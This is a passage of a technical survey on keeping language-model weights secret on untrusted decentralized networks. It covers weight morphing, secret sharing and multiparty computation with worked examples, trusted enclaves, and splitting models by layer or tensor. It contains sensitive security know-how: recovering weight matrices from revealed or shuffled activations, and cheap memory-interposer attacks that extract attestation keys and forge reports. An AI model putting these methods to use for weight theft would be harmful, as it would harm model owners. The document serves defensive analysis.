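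These results correspond to excludability ratios of 0.6 and 0.8. Both are far above the 0.1 that Long and colleagues consider sufficient, but below the standard of more than 1 that Long set in 2024. They are also higher than the roughly 0.4 that Martic and colleagues found for a network with one layer missing, even though this attacker has every layer. This suggests that a complete set of weights is of little use if none of the layers fit together.

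An attacker who copies real stages starts with more connections intact than the test assumed. The test broke the connection between every pair of neighboring layers, but an operator who copies a five-layer stage gets five layers that still work together. A 30-layer model split into six such stages would have five broken connections instead of 29. Long and colleagues note that when they broke only a few connections, the best learning rate was closer to the one used for ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report how much retraining that case required, although it is the one an attacker on an actual network would face. The amount could be much lower than 60%.

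The baseline is also narrow. The 60% is relative to training a fresh model until it reaches a perplexity of 20 on FineWeb, not to what Meta spent on training Llama. The baseline run needed only 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 17. Perplexity on web text is a poor measure of harder skills, such as programming or mathematics, which may account for much of the cost of a proprietary model. The real ratio would be lower than 0.6 if retraining restored those skills early and higher if it restored them late or not at all, but the tests don't measure this.

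Like the completion-hardness results, these figures are upper bounds on the resources a thief needs. Long and colleagues retrained the stitched weights, but they don't describe a run in which the attacker learns only the bridge matrices and keeps everything else fixed. They acknowledge that an attacker who saw activations from the same input at both times could solve for a bridge directly, which would bring the ratio close to zero, but they consider this attack impractical and easy to defend against.

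All the experiments ran on single machines that simulated a network, and none covered side channels such as timing. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. The method depends on that assumption because nobody can verify that an operator has deleted a transform.

### Pluralis's training runs in 2026

The published record doesn't show that Pluralis used the transforms in its public training runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the 8.6-billion-parameter run, which lasted from May 14 to June 23, and presents Unextractable Protocol Models as an extension of the approach. That run used AdamW, which is incompatible with the transforms, so it couldn't have used the method as published. Pluralis describes its 13-billion-parameter run in September as a systems test of Agora's upgraded architecture.

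The 8.6-billion-parameter model had seven stages of four to six layers each. Combining copies of these stages from different times would break the six connections between stages but leave the other 25 connections between neighboring layers intact. The retraining test on Llama broke every connection between neighboring layers.

Adding the transforms would also mean changing how new machines join. In that run, an outside contributor started from a saved copy of a stage, which Pluralis' machines refreshed every 500 training steps. If the network had transformed its weights every 100 steps, as in the GPT-2 timing test, a saved copy could have been several transforms out of date. An honest newcomer, like an attacker, would then have held weights that no longer fit. The network would have to give newcomers a current copy or the missing bridge matrix. Avraham and colleagues already let Pluralis'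 own machines copy the current weights directly from others in the same stage, but gave contributors the saved copies to reduce the load on those machines.

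## The case that only secret sharing hides weights

Morphing keeps changing the numbers in a shard, but every operator still holds working layers in readable memory. Many cryptographers would also require that the numbers an operator holds contain no information about the weights. Splitting a model can't meet this requirement, because it only determines which operator can read which weights. Secret sharing can meet it by turning each weight into several random-looking numbers, called shares, and giving them to different operators. Martic and colleagues noted that, unlike splitting, secret sharing comes with a mathematical guarantee as long as the operators don't collude.

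### Hiding one weight

Suppose one weight of a model is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so results wrap around to 0 after 100. If the owner splits the model, the operator who receives the part containing this weight stores the number 37.

To split a weight of 37 with additive sharing, the owner draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 82, and gives it to operator A. Operator B gets 37 − 82, which wraps around to 56. To recover the weight, the operators add their shares and get 82 + 56 = 138, which wraps around to 37.

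The owner drew 82 without looking at the weight, so A learns nothing about the weight from it. B's number, 56, depends on the weight but is consistent with every possible weight. The weight is 0 if A holds 45, 1 if A holds 46, 37 if A holds 82, and 100 if A holds 44. Since A's number is equally likely to be any of the 101 values, 56 gives B no evidence for one weight over another.

Cryptographers call this property perfect secrecy. For every possible weight *w* and every share *s*:

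P(*weight* = *w* | *share* = *s*) = P(*weight* = *w*)

If B thought there was a 5% chance that the weight was 37 before seeing the share, B should still think so afterward. More computing power or a cleverer algorithm doesn't help. This is the main difference from completion hardness, where a better retraining method can always make the attack easier.

Additive sharing has a practical weakness, which is that losing one share destroys the weight. Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, avoids this by hiding the weight in a line. The owner picks a random slope, say 20, and uses the line

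*f*(*x*) = 37 + 20*x*

Three operators receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 77 and 97. Any two points determine the line. From 57 and 77, for example, two operators can calculate that the line rises by 20 per step and so equals 37 at *x* = 0. A single point is consistent with every possible weight. The share 57 would also fit a weight of 90 with a slope of 68, since 90 + 68 = 158 wraps around to 57.

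This is a two-of-three scheme. More generally, the owner can hide the weight in a polynomial of degree *t*, so that any *t* + 1 shares recover it (*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025).

Real weights are fractions, so the owner first has to convert them to whole numbers. The usual method, described in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to multiply each weight by a large power of two and round. With 18 bits of precision, a weight of 0.25 becomes 65,536. The arithmetic wraps around at a much larger number than 101, such as 2⁶⁴.

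Secret sharing also takes far more storage than splitting. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If eight operators each hold an eighth of it, each shard is 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming GPU. With secret sharing, every party needs a share of every weight, and each share takes 8 bytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Each party must therefore store 560 gigabytes, which fills seven data-center GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. This is a serious drawback for volunteer networks, which rely on small machines.

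### Calculating with shares

Secure multiparty computation lets the operators run the model by calculating on their shares, without revealing the weights.

A and B can add shared numbers without sending each other messages. Suppose they also hold 60 and 66 as shares of an activation, 25. Each adds their own two shares. A gets 142, which wraps to 41, and B gets 122, which wraps to 21. These are valid shares of 37 + 25 = 62. The operators can also multiply a shared number by a number that everyone knows without sending messages.

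Multiplying two shared numbers is harder, because the product depends on combinations of A's and B's shares that neither can compute alone. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. The operators receive shares of all three before the user's request arrives. To multiply the weight *w* by the activation *x*, they then do the following:

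1. Each operator subtracts their share of *a* from their share of *w*, and their share of *b* from their share of *x*.
2. They send each other the results and add them up, so both now know *d* = *w* − *a* and *e* = *x* − *b*.
3. Each operator computes *c* + *db* + *ea*, using their own shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. One of them also adds *de*.

This works because *wx* = (*d* + *a*)(*e* + *b*) = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*. With the numbers above, and 15 and 8 as the random pair:

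| | Actual value | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 37 | 82 | 56 |
| Activation *x* | 25 | 60 | 66 |
| *a* | 15 | 50 | 66 |
| *b* | 8 | 90 | 19 |
| *c* = *ab* | 19 | 33 | 87 |
| *d* = *w* − *a* (both see the value) | 22 | 32 | 91 |
| *e* = *x* − *b* (both see the value) | 17 | 71 | 47 |
| Product *wx* | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The product is 37 × 25 = 925, which wraps around to 16, the sum of the shares 5 and 11. Both operators have seen *d* = 22, but *a* could be any value, so the weight could be too.

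The operators have to use a fresh triple every time. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that if two secret values have the same mask, subtracting one masked value from the other reveals the difference between the secrets. In many designs, a separate dealer makes the triples and hands them out, and a dealer who remembers *a* = 15 and learns *d* = 22 can add them to get the weight. The operators can instead generate the triples together, but this takes more computing and communication.

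The operators can do a whole matrix multiplication in one exchange, because they can send all the masked numbers at once. The nonlinear steps are the slow part. These include softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions), normalization, and the activation function in the feed-forward block. They require exponentials, square roots, divisions and comparisons, which the operators can't do on each share separately. For example, an operator who holds only 82 or only 56 can't tell whether the hidden number is above or below 50. The operators have to build each step from many small multiplications and comparisons, sending messages back and forth.

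According to Li and colleagues, a nonlinear step usually takes dozens of rounds of messages, and earlier studies attribute 75% to 90% of total latency to such steps. A typical layer has four nonlinear steps, so at 24 rounds each, a 70-layer model would need 6,720 rounds per token. With an internet delay of 50 milliseconds each way, waiting alone would take more than five and a half minutes per token, compared with 3.5 seconds for tensor splitting.

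Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds by sharing the function as well as the numbers. The two parties reveal a masked version of the input, each evaluates its share of the function on it, and their results add up to the right answer. Most of the work moves to the preparation stage, where someone has to generate large keys and deliver them to the parties. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) stress in *Beyond Latency* that the keys can't be reused, and that earlier studies commonly left key preparation out of their timings.

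### Why the operators can't just reveal the activations

The operators could save work by revealing the activations to each other while keeping their shares of the weights secret. Multiplying a secret-shared weight by a known activation needs no triple, and once the operators have revealed a layer's output, they can calculate the nonlinear step on ordinary numbers.

This shortcut gives away the weights anyway. A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix *W*, and anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs can solve for the matrix. Suppose *W* is a 2-by-2 matrix and an operator sees two examples:

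(1, 2) → (7, 11)

(1, 1) → (5, 6)

The inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the outputs, (2, 5), must be the second row of *W*. Subtracting that from (5, 6) gives the first row, (3, 1), so the operator now knows the entire matrix.

In general, for input vectors with *d* numbers, *d* linearly independent inputs are enough. If *X* is the matrix with these inputs as its rows and *Y* holds the matching outputs, then

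*Y* = *XW*, so *W* = *X*⁻¹*Y*

Every token supplies one vector. For a BLOOM matrix that takes vectors of 14,336 numbers, about fifteen prompts of 1,000 tokens could be enough if the vectors are varied enough. Rounding makes the solution approximate, but the operator can improve it with more examples. Each share by itself is still perfectly secret, but the operators have revealed other numbers that determine the weights.

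Some designers have tried to keep the shortcut by shuffling the activations before revealing them. Many nonlinear steps work on each number separately, so the order doesn't matter, and whoever shuffled the numbers can put the results back in order. Even a vector of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, far too many to guess. The speed gains are large. *PermLLM* (2024), one of these designs, has "within 3 Seconds" in its title, a figure for a wide-area network.

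Li and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't have to guess the order. In their setting, a client computes the nonlinear steps for a server that wants to keep its weights secret. The client sends the same prompt repeatedly and gets nearly the same activations each time, in a different order. The values differ slightly because secure computation has to round after each multiplication, and the usual method introduces a tiny random error. The client can match each number in one vector to the closest number in another to put all the vectors in a common order, then solve for the weights as above. The rows and columns of the recovered matrices are in an unknown order, but this doesn't matter as long as neighboring layers use the same order.

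Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. It matched more than 98% of the numbers correctly, and they estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The stolen GPT-2 was initially much worse than the original, with a perplexity of 47.92 on Wikipedia text against 21.11, but a few minutes of fine-tuning brought it down to 21.15. They expect the recovered weights to be less accurate for larger models, which they didn't test. Still, the attacker recovered these models' weights while following every rule of the protocol, even though shuffling was supposed to make that practically impossible.

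Other designs are fast because they don't rely on secret sharing for the weights. *STIP*, a three-party system, takes 31.7 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and reports only 12% extra latency for a proprietary 70-billion-parameter model in production. It uses trusted execution environments to protect the weights against extraction. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) instead fine-tunes a model so that only part of it has to stay private. That might suit a company that has adapted an open model, but it doesn't help an owner whose entire model is secret.

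### How slow the full protocol is

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems published since 2022. The largest conventional model that any of them ran under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, on a 2024 system called SIGMA. Comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 ran models of at most 7 or 8 billion parameters.

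The table shows their figures for three well-known systems based on secure multiparty computation. PUMA dates from 2023 and is now mainly a baseline.

| System | Parameters | Parties | Weights hidden from | Test conditions | Time per token | Data sent per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | 7–13 billion | 2 and a dealer | The client | GPUs, fast local network, key preparation not counted | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
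| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 3 | Each of the three parties | 20-gigabit local network, all phases counted | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 2 | The client | CPUs, all phases counted | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the systems make different assumptions and their figures include different overheads. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one whose published results were directly comparable. Even the figures for a single system vary. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, while the 164 seconds is the time for one additional token after the system has processed the prompt.

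SIGMA's time looks best, but it leaves out the keys, which take up 255 to 419 gigabytes per query. A 2026 system by Ma and colleagues runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on smaller models, with keys that are 20% to 24% smaller. If the same speedup held for SIGMA's 13-billion-parameter test, a token would take roughly 25 to 31 seconds. Ma and colleagues mainly aim to protect the user's input, so they treat the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise, but their method also works with secret-shared weights.

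Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems protect both the prompt and the weights. In the common two-party design, however, the model's owner runs the server, so the weights are secret only from the client. An owner who wants to use strangers' machines has to secret-share the weights among the operators, as in PUMA's three-party design. Das and colleagues note that matrix multiplications require more resources when the weights are also shared.

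Homomorphic encryption has a similar limitation. In the usual arrangement, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the client encrypts only the prompt, so an untrusted operator can't read the prompt but can still read the weights on its server. The method is also slow. One such system, NEXUS, takes 52 seconds per token when its running time is averaged over 32 requests, and about 28 minutes for a single request.

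Only projections exist for larger models. Das and colleagues extrapolated the measured costs to a model with 70 billion parameters and got about 115 seconds per token for SIGMA, 27 minutes for PUMA and 2.3 hours for BumbleBee. Without protection, generating a token takes tens of milliseconds on one GPU server. To check their method, they predicted SIGMA's time for a 13-billion-parameter model from its smaller tests and came within 7.7% of the measured result. But 70 billion parameters is about five times the size of the largest model measured, so they claim only the order of magnitude.

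These projections mostly assume fast networks. The three systems would exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token at this size, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. SIGMA would also need about 1.4 terabytes of new keys for every forward pass. Das and colleagues estimate that delivering them would take 20 minutes over a fast local network. Delivery would take 31 hours at 100 megabits per second.

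Borzunov and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation as a possible future way to keep Petals users' prompts private. Petals produced a token from the much larger BLOOM in about 1.2 seconds. A delay of several minutes per token under secure multiparty computation might be tolerable for a short yes-or-no answer about a medical record, but not for a chatbot.

### What happens when operators collude

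With secret sharing, the secrecy of the weights depends on how many operators collude rather than on what one operator can read. In the two-of-three scheme, any two operators can pool their shares and recover every weight without retraining. They can do this privately after the calculation is over, so the other participants cannot notice.

The security of secret sharing is therefore all or nothing. Someone with seven of eight additive shares knows nothing about any weight, but the eighth share gives them the whole model. If the model is split into ordinary shards instead, seven of the eight already contain seven-eighths of the model, and an attacker only has to replace the rest. An owner who uses secret sharing has to be confident that the number of colluding operators stays below the threshold, which is difficult if one person can register several machines under false names.

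A higher threshold makes collusion harder but has drawbacks. Eight-way additive sharing of the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 4,480 gigabytes in total, and the service would stop whenever one of the eight operators went offline. Communication also grows with the number of parties. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that in earlier systems designed to withstand cheating, it grows with the square of the number of parties, so going from three parties to nine would multiply it by nine. In the paper's own system it grows in direct proportion, so the same change would multiply it by three.

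Cheating is a separate problem from collusion. Of the systems Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol, and only four are designed for parties who may break it, as operators on an open network can.

An attacker could also collect shares over time, serving as A this month and as B the next. The operators can prevent this by refreshing the shares. If A adds 30 to 82 and B subtracts 30 from 56, they hold 11 and 26, which still add up to 37. An attacker who adds the old 82 to the new 26 gets 108, or 7 after wrapping around, and learns nothing about the weight. As with morphing, this works only if the operators delete their old numbers and the attacker misses at least one refresh. The advantage over morphing is that an attacker with mismatched shares has no working layers to retrain.

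The owner could combine secret sharing with splitting the model into stages to reduce the load on each machine. With eight stages and two operators per stage, each of the sixteen operators would store 70 gigabytes instead of 560. But the two operators in any stage could together recover an eighth of the model, and operators would still have to exchange messages for every nonlinear step.

The need for independent operators also slows the calculation. Huang and colleagues argue that it is hard to guarantee that parties won't collude if all their servers are in the same place, especially if one provider controls them. They therefore treat wide-area networks as the realistic setting. In their tests, the round-trip delay was 70 milliseconds on a wide-area network and 0.02 milliseconds on a local one. The fastest results in the table come from local networks, where it is hardest to be sure that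 the parties are independent.

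## The case for sealed hardware on operators' machines

Secure multiparty computation is slow largely because the operators have to keep exchanging messages. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, avoids this by running the whole calculation on one machine while preventing the machine's owner from accessing it. The processor encrypts a reserved part of memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. A model owner can therefore send an operator the complete model in encrypted form, instead of splitting it among several operators, and the machine decrypts it only inside the enclave.

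Intel and AMD build enclaves into their server processors. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Intel's older SGX protects parts of a single program. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

One server can hold a very large model this way. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a machine with eight B200 GPUs, each with about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, which together could hold four copies of BLOOM. Few volunteers own such a server, so the approach suits professional operators better than a project like Petals.

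### From an encrypted file to a paid answer

NEAR AI has proposed a network in which developers publish encrypted weights and earn money whenever someone uses them. On Intel and Nvidia hardware, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator downloads the encrypted weights and starts a virtual machine with software that the model owner has approved. The processor measures this software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
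2. The processor signs the hash with an attestation key, and a certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. This step is remote attestation.
3. The owner's server checks both reports. If the hash matches the approved software, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
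4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted link.
5. The user sends an encrypted prompt. The model runs, and the answer leaves the virtual machine in encrypted form.
6. In NEAR AI's design, each request comes with proof of payment, and the user gets back proof of the computing used. The software in the enclave can turn away unpaid requests, so the owner can charge for a model on somebody else's machine.

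If the hardware works as intended, the weights and prompts stay secret, and the user can check which model produced the answer.

Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted there but protected by access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid's list of encrypted connections covers the links to and between the GPUs but not the memory, which fits the second account better. If that account is right, access controls, not encryption, keep the weights secret inside the GPU.

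### Close to normal speed

The GPUs compute on unencrypted data, so the arithmetic takes no longer than usual. The extra work is encrypting data that travels to, from and between them.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on the same server with the protection on and off. For a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. In one eight-GPU run with 32 simultaneous requests, the protected model produced 2,449 tokens per second, or about 77 per request. By comparison, SIGMA needed at least 23 seconds to produce one token from a much smaller model.

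However, the serving software has to suit the hardware. With an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, confidential mode cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34% to 39%. The GPU normally starts on the next token while the previous one is still travelling to the CPU, but in confidential mode it had to wait for that transfer. Nvidia's software patches removed nearly all of the delay.

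Confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the processor sends to the GPU. In another test, the 185 commands in each step added 2.28 milliseconds to the normal 4.51. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command.

Tests on Nvidia's older H100 gave mixed results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports about 21% more latency for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% more for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

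Loading a model takes much longer than usual because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of 3. This delay matters a great deal to an operator who keeps switching models, but hardly at all if a model stays on the GPU for days. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested frequent switching in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection.

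### The operator can open the machine

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but didn't test whether it keeps an attacker out. The main objection is that chip makers designed server enclaves for data centers, where the customer distrusts the provider's software but relies on the provider to guard the building. On an open network, the person with a reason to steal the weights may have the server at home.

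The weak point is how these processors encrypt their main memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out a secret by matching it against known values. Intel's SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel changed the method so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

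To watch or alter the traffic, researchers place a small circuit board, or interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about 170,000 dollars. Since 2025, researchers have published four much cheaper attacks:

| Attack | Memory | Protections affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | 50 dollars | Redirected protected memory so that they could corrupt or replay it |
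| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted a signing key and forged attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted Intel's attestation key and forged reports; extracted other signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 200 dollars | Took control of a protected virtual machine on TDX and forged reports; achieved less on AMD |

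The costs don't include the server. The details of Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025), and those of WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness from the one behind TEE.fail. The processor can't check whether encrypted data is current, so the attack device silently discards new writes and the processor reads old data. The cost estimate for that device comes from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

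Forged attestation is the most serious of these results for a model owner. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they extracted to sign a report that any software was running in an Intel enclave. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. They could then pass the attestation checks while running a language-model application with no protection.

They don't describe stealing a proprietary model. But if an owner's server accepted such a report, it would send the decryption key to an unprotected program, and the operator would have every weight without any retraining. Anyone with a suitable server, some skill and 1,000 dollars' worth of equipment could then obtain a model that cost 200 million dollars to train.

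Adding operators increases the risk of the weights leaking, because each operator holds the complete model. If each of 100 operators independently had a 1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 63%.

The chip makers don't dispute the findings. In its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that several recent generations of Xeon processors were affected and repeated that its protection doesn't cover such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope.

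An operator may not even need to open the server's case. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 attack from ETH Zurich that needs only control of the server's own software and firmware, which any operator has. It gave the researchers access to protected memory on recent AMD processors and let them forge attestation reports. AMD responded with firmware updates. A later attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), did both by a related method.

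A model owner can refuse to send keys to machines without the latest updates, but this works only if the machines report their versions accurately. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive the attestation key. An insecure machine can then pass as updated.

NEAR AI's proposal describes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, as "an addressable problem." That may be fair for flaws that an update can fix, but it isn't true of the memory attacks on processors already in use.

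### Checking who keeps the machine

Until better hardware is available, the practical remedy is to check who has physical control of the machine. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai proposes that a trusted organization, such as a cloud provider, sign a certificate for the unique ID of every processor it looks after. The model owner's server then releases the key only if the ID in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. An attestation key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other machine's ID. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

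Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a particular connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while diverting the data to another machine.

An organization's certificate is only as trustworthy as the physical security of its machines. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach those machines. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that data-center maintenance staff, for example, could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. Still, getting an interposer into a guarded building is much harder than installing one at home.

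The remedy also makes these networks much less open. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examined how blockchain networks responded to WireTap and TEE.fail. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. If a model owner accepts only machines in approved data centers, sealed hardware offers strong protection and slows the model little, but the owner is no longer relying on strangers to run it.

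### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, designers had to choose between a slow enclave on the processor and a fast but unprotected GPU, so some split the model between the two. The enclave holds a few layers the designers consider sensitive, and the GPU runs the rest. This resembles the arrangement between Alice and Bob, except that both parts are on the thief's machine. The operator has most of the weights and can record the activations entering and leaving the enclave.

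*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) examined models that run on users' own devices with only some of their layers inside sealed hardware, and found that some of these splits leak private information. Hiding a few layers may therefore protect a model less well than hiding all of them.

Talaria, a newer hybrid, shows why masking doesn't easily solve the problem. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to hide users' prompts from a cloud provider that owns the model. The GPU does all the multiplications by weights, and the enclave does everything else, including normalization and softmax. The enclave adds a random mask to each activation before sending it to the GPU.

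Suppose the activation is 25, the weight is 37 and the mask is 8. The enclave sends the GPU 25 + 8 = 33, and the GPU returns 33 × 37 = 1,221. The enclave subtracts 8 × 37 = 296 and gets 925, the correct product. It can find the 296 without knowing the weight because the GPU multiplied a set of public numbers by the weights during setup. If one of these numbers was 2, the GPU returned 74, and the enclave can multiply 2 and 74 by a secret 4 to get the mask, 8, and its correction, 296. The real system does this with matrices. In the researchers' tests, it reduced an attacker's success at reconstructing the text from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

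The GPU still holds the weight 37 in plain form, so Talaria doesn't stop an operator from copying the model. Masking the weights instead is much harder. The enclave could give the GPU a masked weight of 37 + 8 = 45 and later subtract 8 times the activation. But the activations change with every token, so the enclave can't calculate that correction in advance. For a full matrix of random masks, the enclave would have to do as much multiplication as it had handed to the GPU. A mask with a simpler structure would save work, but the operator might be able to remove it.

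## What one operator sees when a model is split by layer, matrix or expert

Ordinary splitting lets each operator read its own shard, whereas secret sharing and sealed hardware are meant to keep every weight unreadable. How the model is split determines what the shard contains and what else passes through the operator's memory and network link.

### Ten layers out of 80

This section uses the example of a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and each layer has 64 query heads and eight key-value heads. Attention compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each token's value to use. The feed-forward block in each layer has 28,672 intermediate numbers, or neurons, and three matrices instead of the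 usual two.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices of attention | 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 million |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 17 million |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 705 million |
| One layer, with normalization | | 856 million |
| Ten layers | | 8.56 billion |
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 8,192 | 1.05 billion |
| Output matrix | 8,192 × 128,256 | 1.05 billion |
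| Whole model | | 70.6 billion |

If eight operators hold ten layers each, an operator in the middle has 12% of the model. At 16 bits per weight, its shard takes up 17 gigabytes on disk and the same in GPU memory. The layers are complete, so the operator can run them on any input, fine-tune them or copy them.

The operator's memory also holds the attention keys and values for every request in progress. In this model they take up about 41 kilobytes per token for ten layers, or 164 megabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The operator receives one vector per token over the network, about 16 kilobytes, and sends one on. It can also record every intermediate result inside its own layers.

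A single stage also reveals much of the architecture. Its software needs the number of heads, the size of each matrix and the order of the calculations to run the layers. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) assumes that an attacker can infer the whole model's design from its own stage. That is safe to assume for Llama, because all 80 layers have the same shape. A middle stage doesn't contain the vocabulary size and doesn't necessarily reveal the number of layers, although a Petals-style directory lists every layer.

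Petals keeps the two ends of the model, the embedding table and the output matrix, on the client, which in this example would give every user about 3% of the weights. An owner who wants to keep those secret too could give the embedding table to the first operator and the output matrix to the last. Each of those two operators would then hold 13.6% of the model.

This would expose the user's text to some operators. The first operator would receive the prompt as token numbers, which anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into words. It could also read the answer, because the program feeds each new token back in at the start. The last operator would see the answer directly, but the prompt only as activations. An owner could avoid both problems by running the first and last parts of the model on its own machines, but those machines would then have to take part in every request.

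### A slice of every layer

With tensor splitting, each of eight operators holds eight query heads, one key-value head and 3,584 feed-forward neurons from every layer, plus an eighth of the embedding table and output matrix. That comes to 8.8 billion weights, or 12.5% of the model. This is about as much as a pipeline operator holds, but it includes no complete layer.

The share can be larger in other models, because engineers don't always split every matrix. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) calculates what each GPU stores when training DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model. In the training library it examines, tensor splitting splits four of the eight main attention matrices in each layer and copies the other four to every GPU. With two GPUs, each has 57% of the attention weights instead of 50%. By the same rule, each of eight GPUs would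 have about 25% instead of 12.5%.

A tensor operator also sees more activations than a pipeline operator. Its slice of the query matrix has to multiply the whole incoming vector, so it needs all 8,192 numbers. Each operator then computes a partial correction of the same length, and the operators add the eight corrections together, usually once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. Every tensor operator therefore sees the full residual stream at 160 points in the model, while a pipeline operator sees it only within its own ten layers. A tensor operator doesn't see the other operators' heads or neurons, but it does see the sum of their contributions, which is relevant to whether it could copy those heads and neurons.

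Such an operator can work out the model's architecture. It takes part in every layer, so it learns how many layers there are, and it can calculate the sizes of the full matrices from the sizes of its slices and the number of operators.

Tensor splitting is rare over the internet because it is slow. At 50 milliseconds each way, these 160 exchanges would take at least 8 seconds per token. Borzunov and colleagues note that engineers typically confine it to the GPUs inside one server or to closely connected processors. On a decentralized network, those GPUs would normally belong to the same operator, so splitting the matrices among them hides nothing from that operator.

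### Some of the experts

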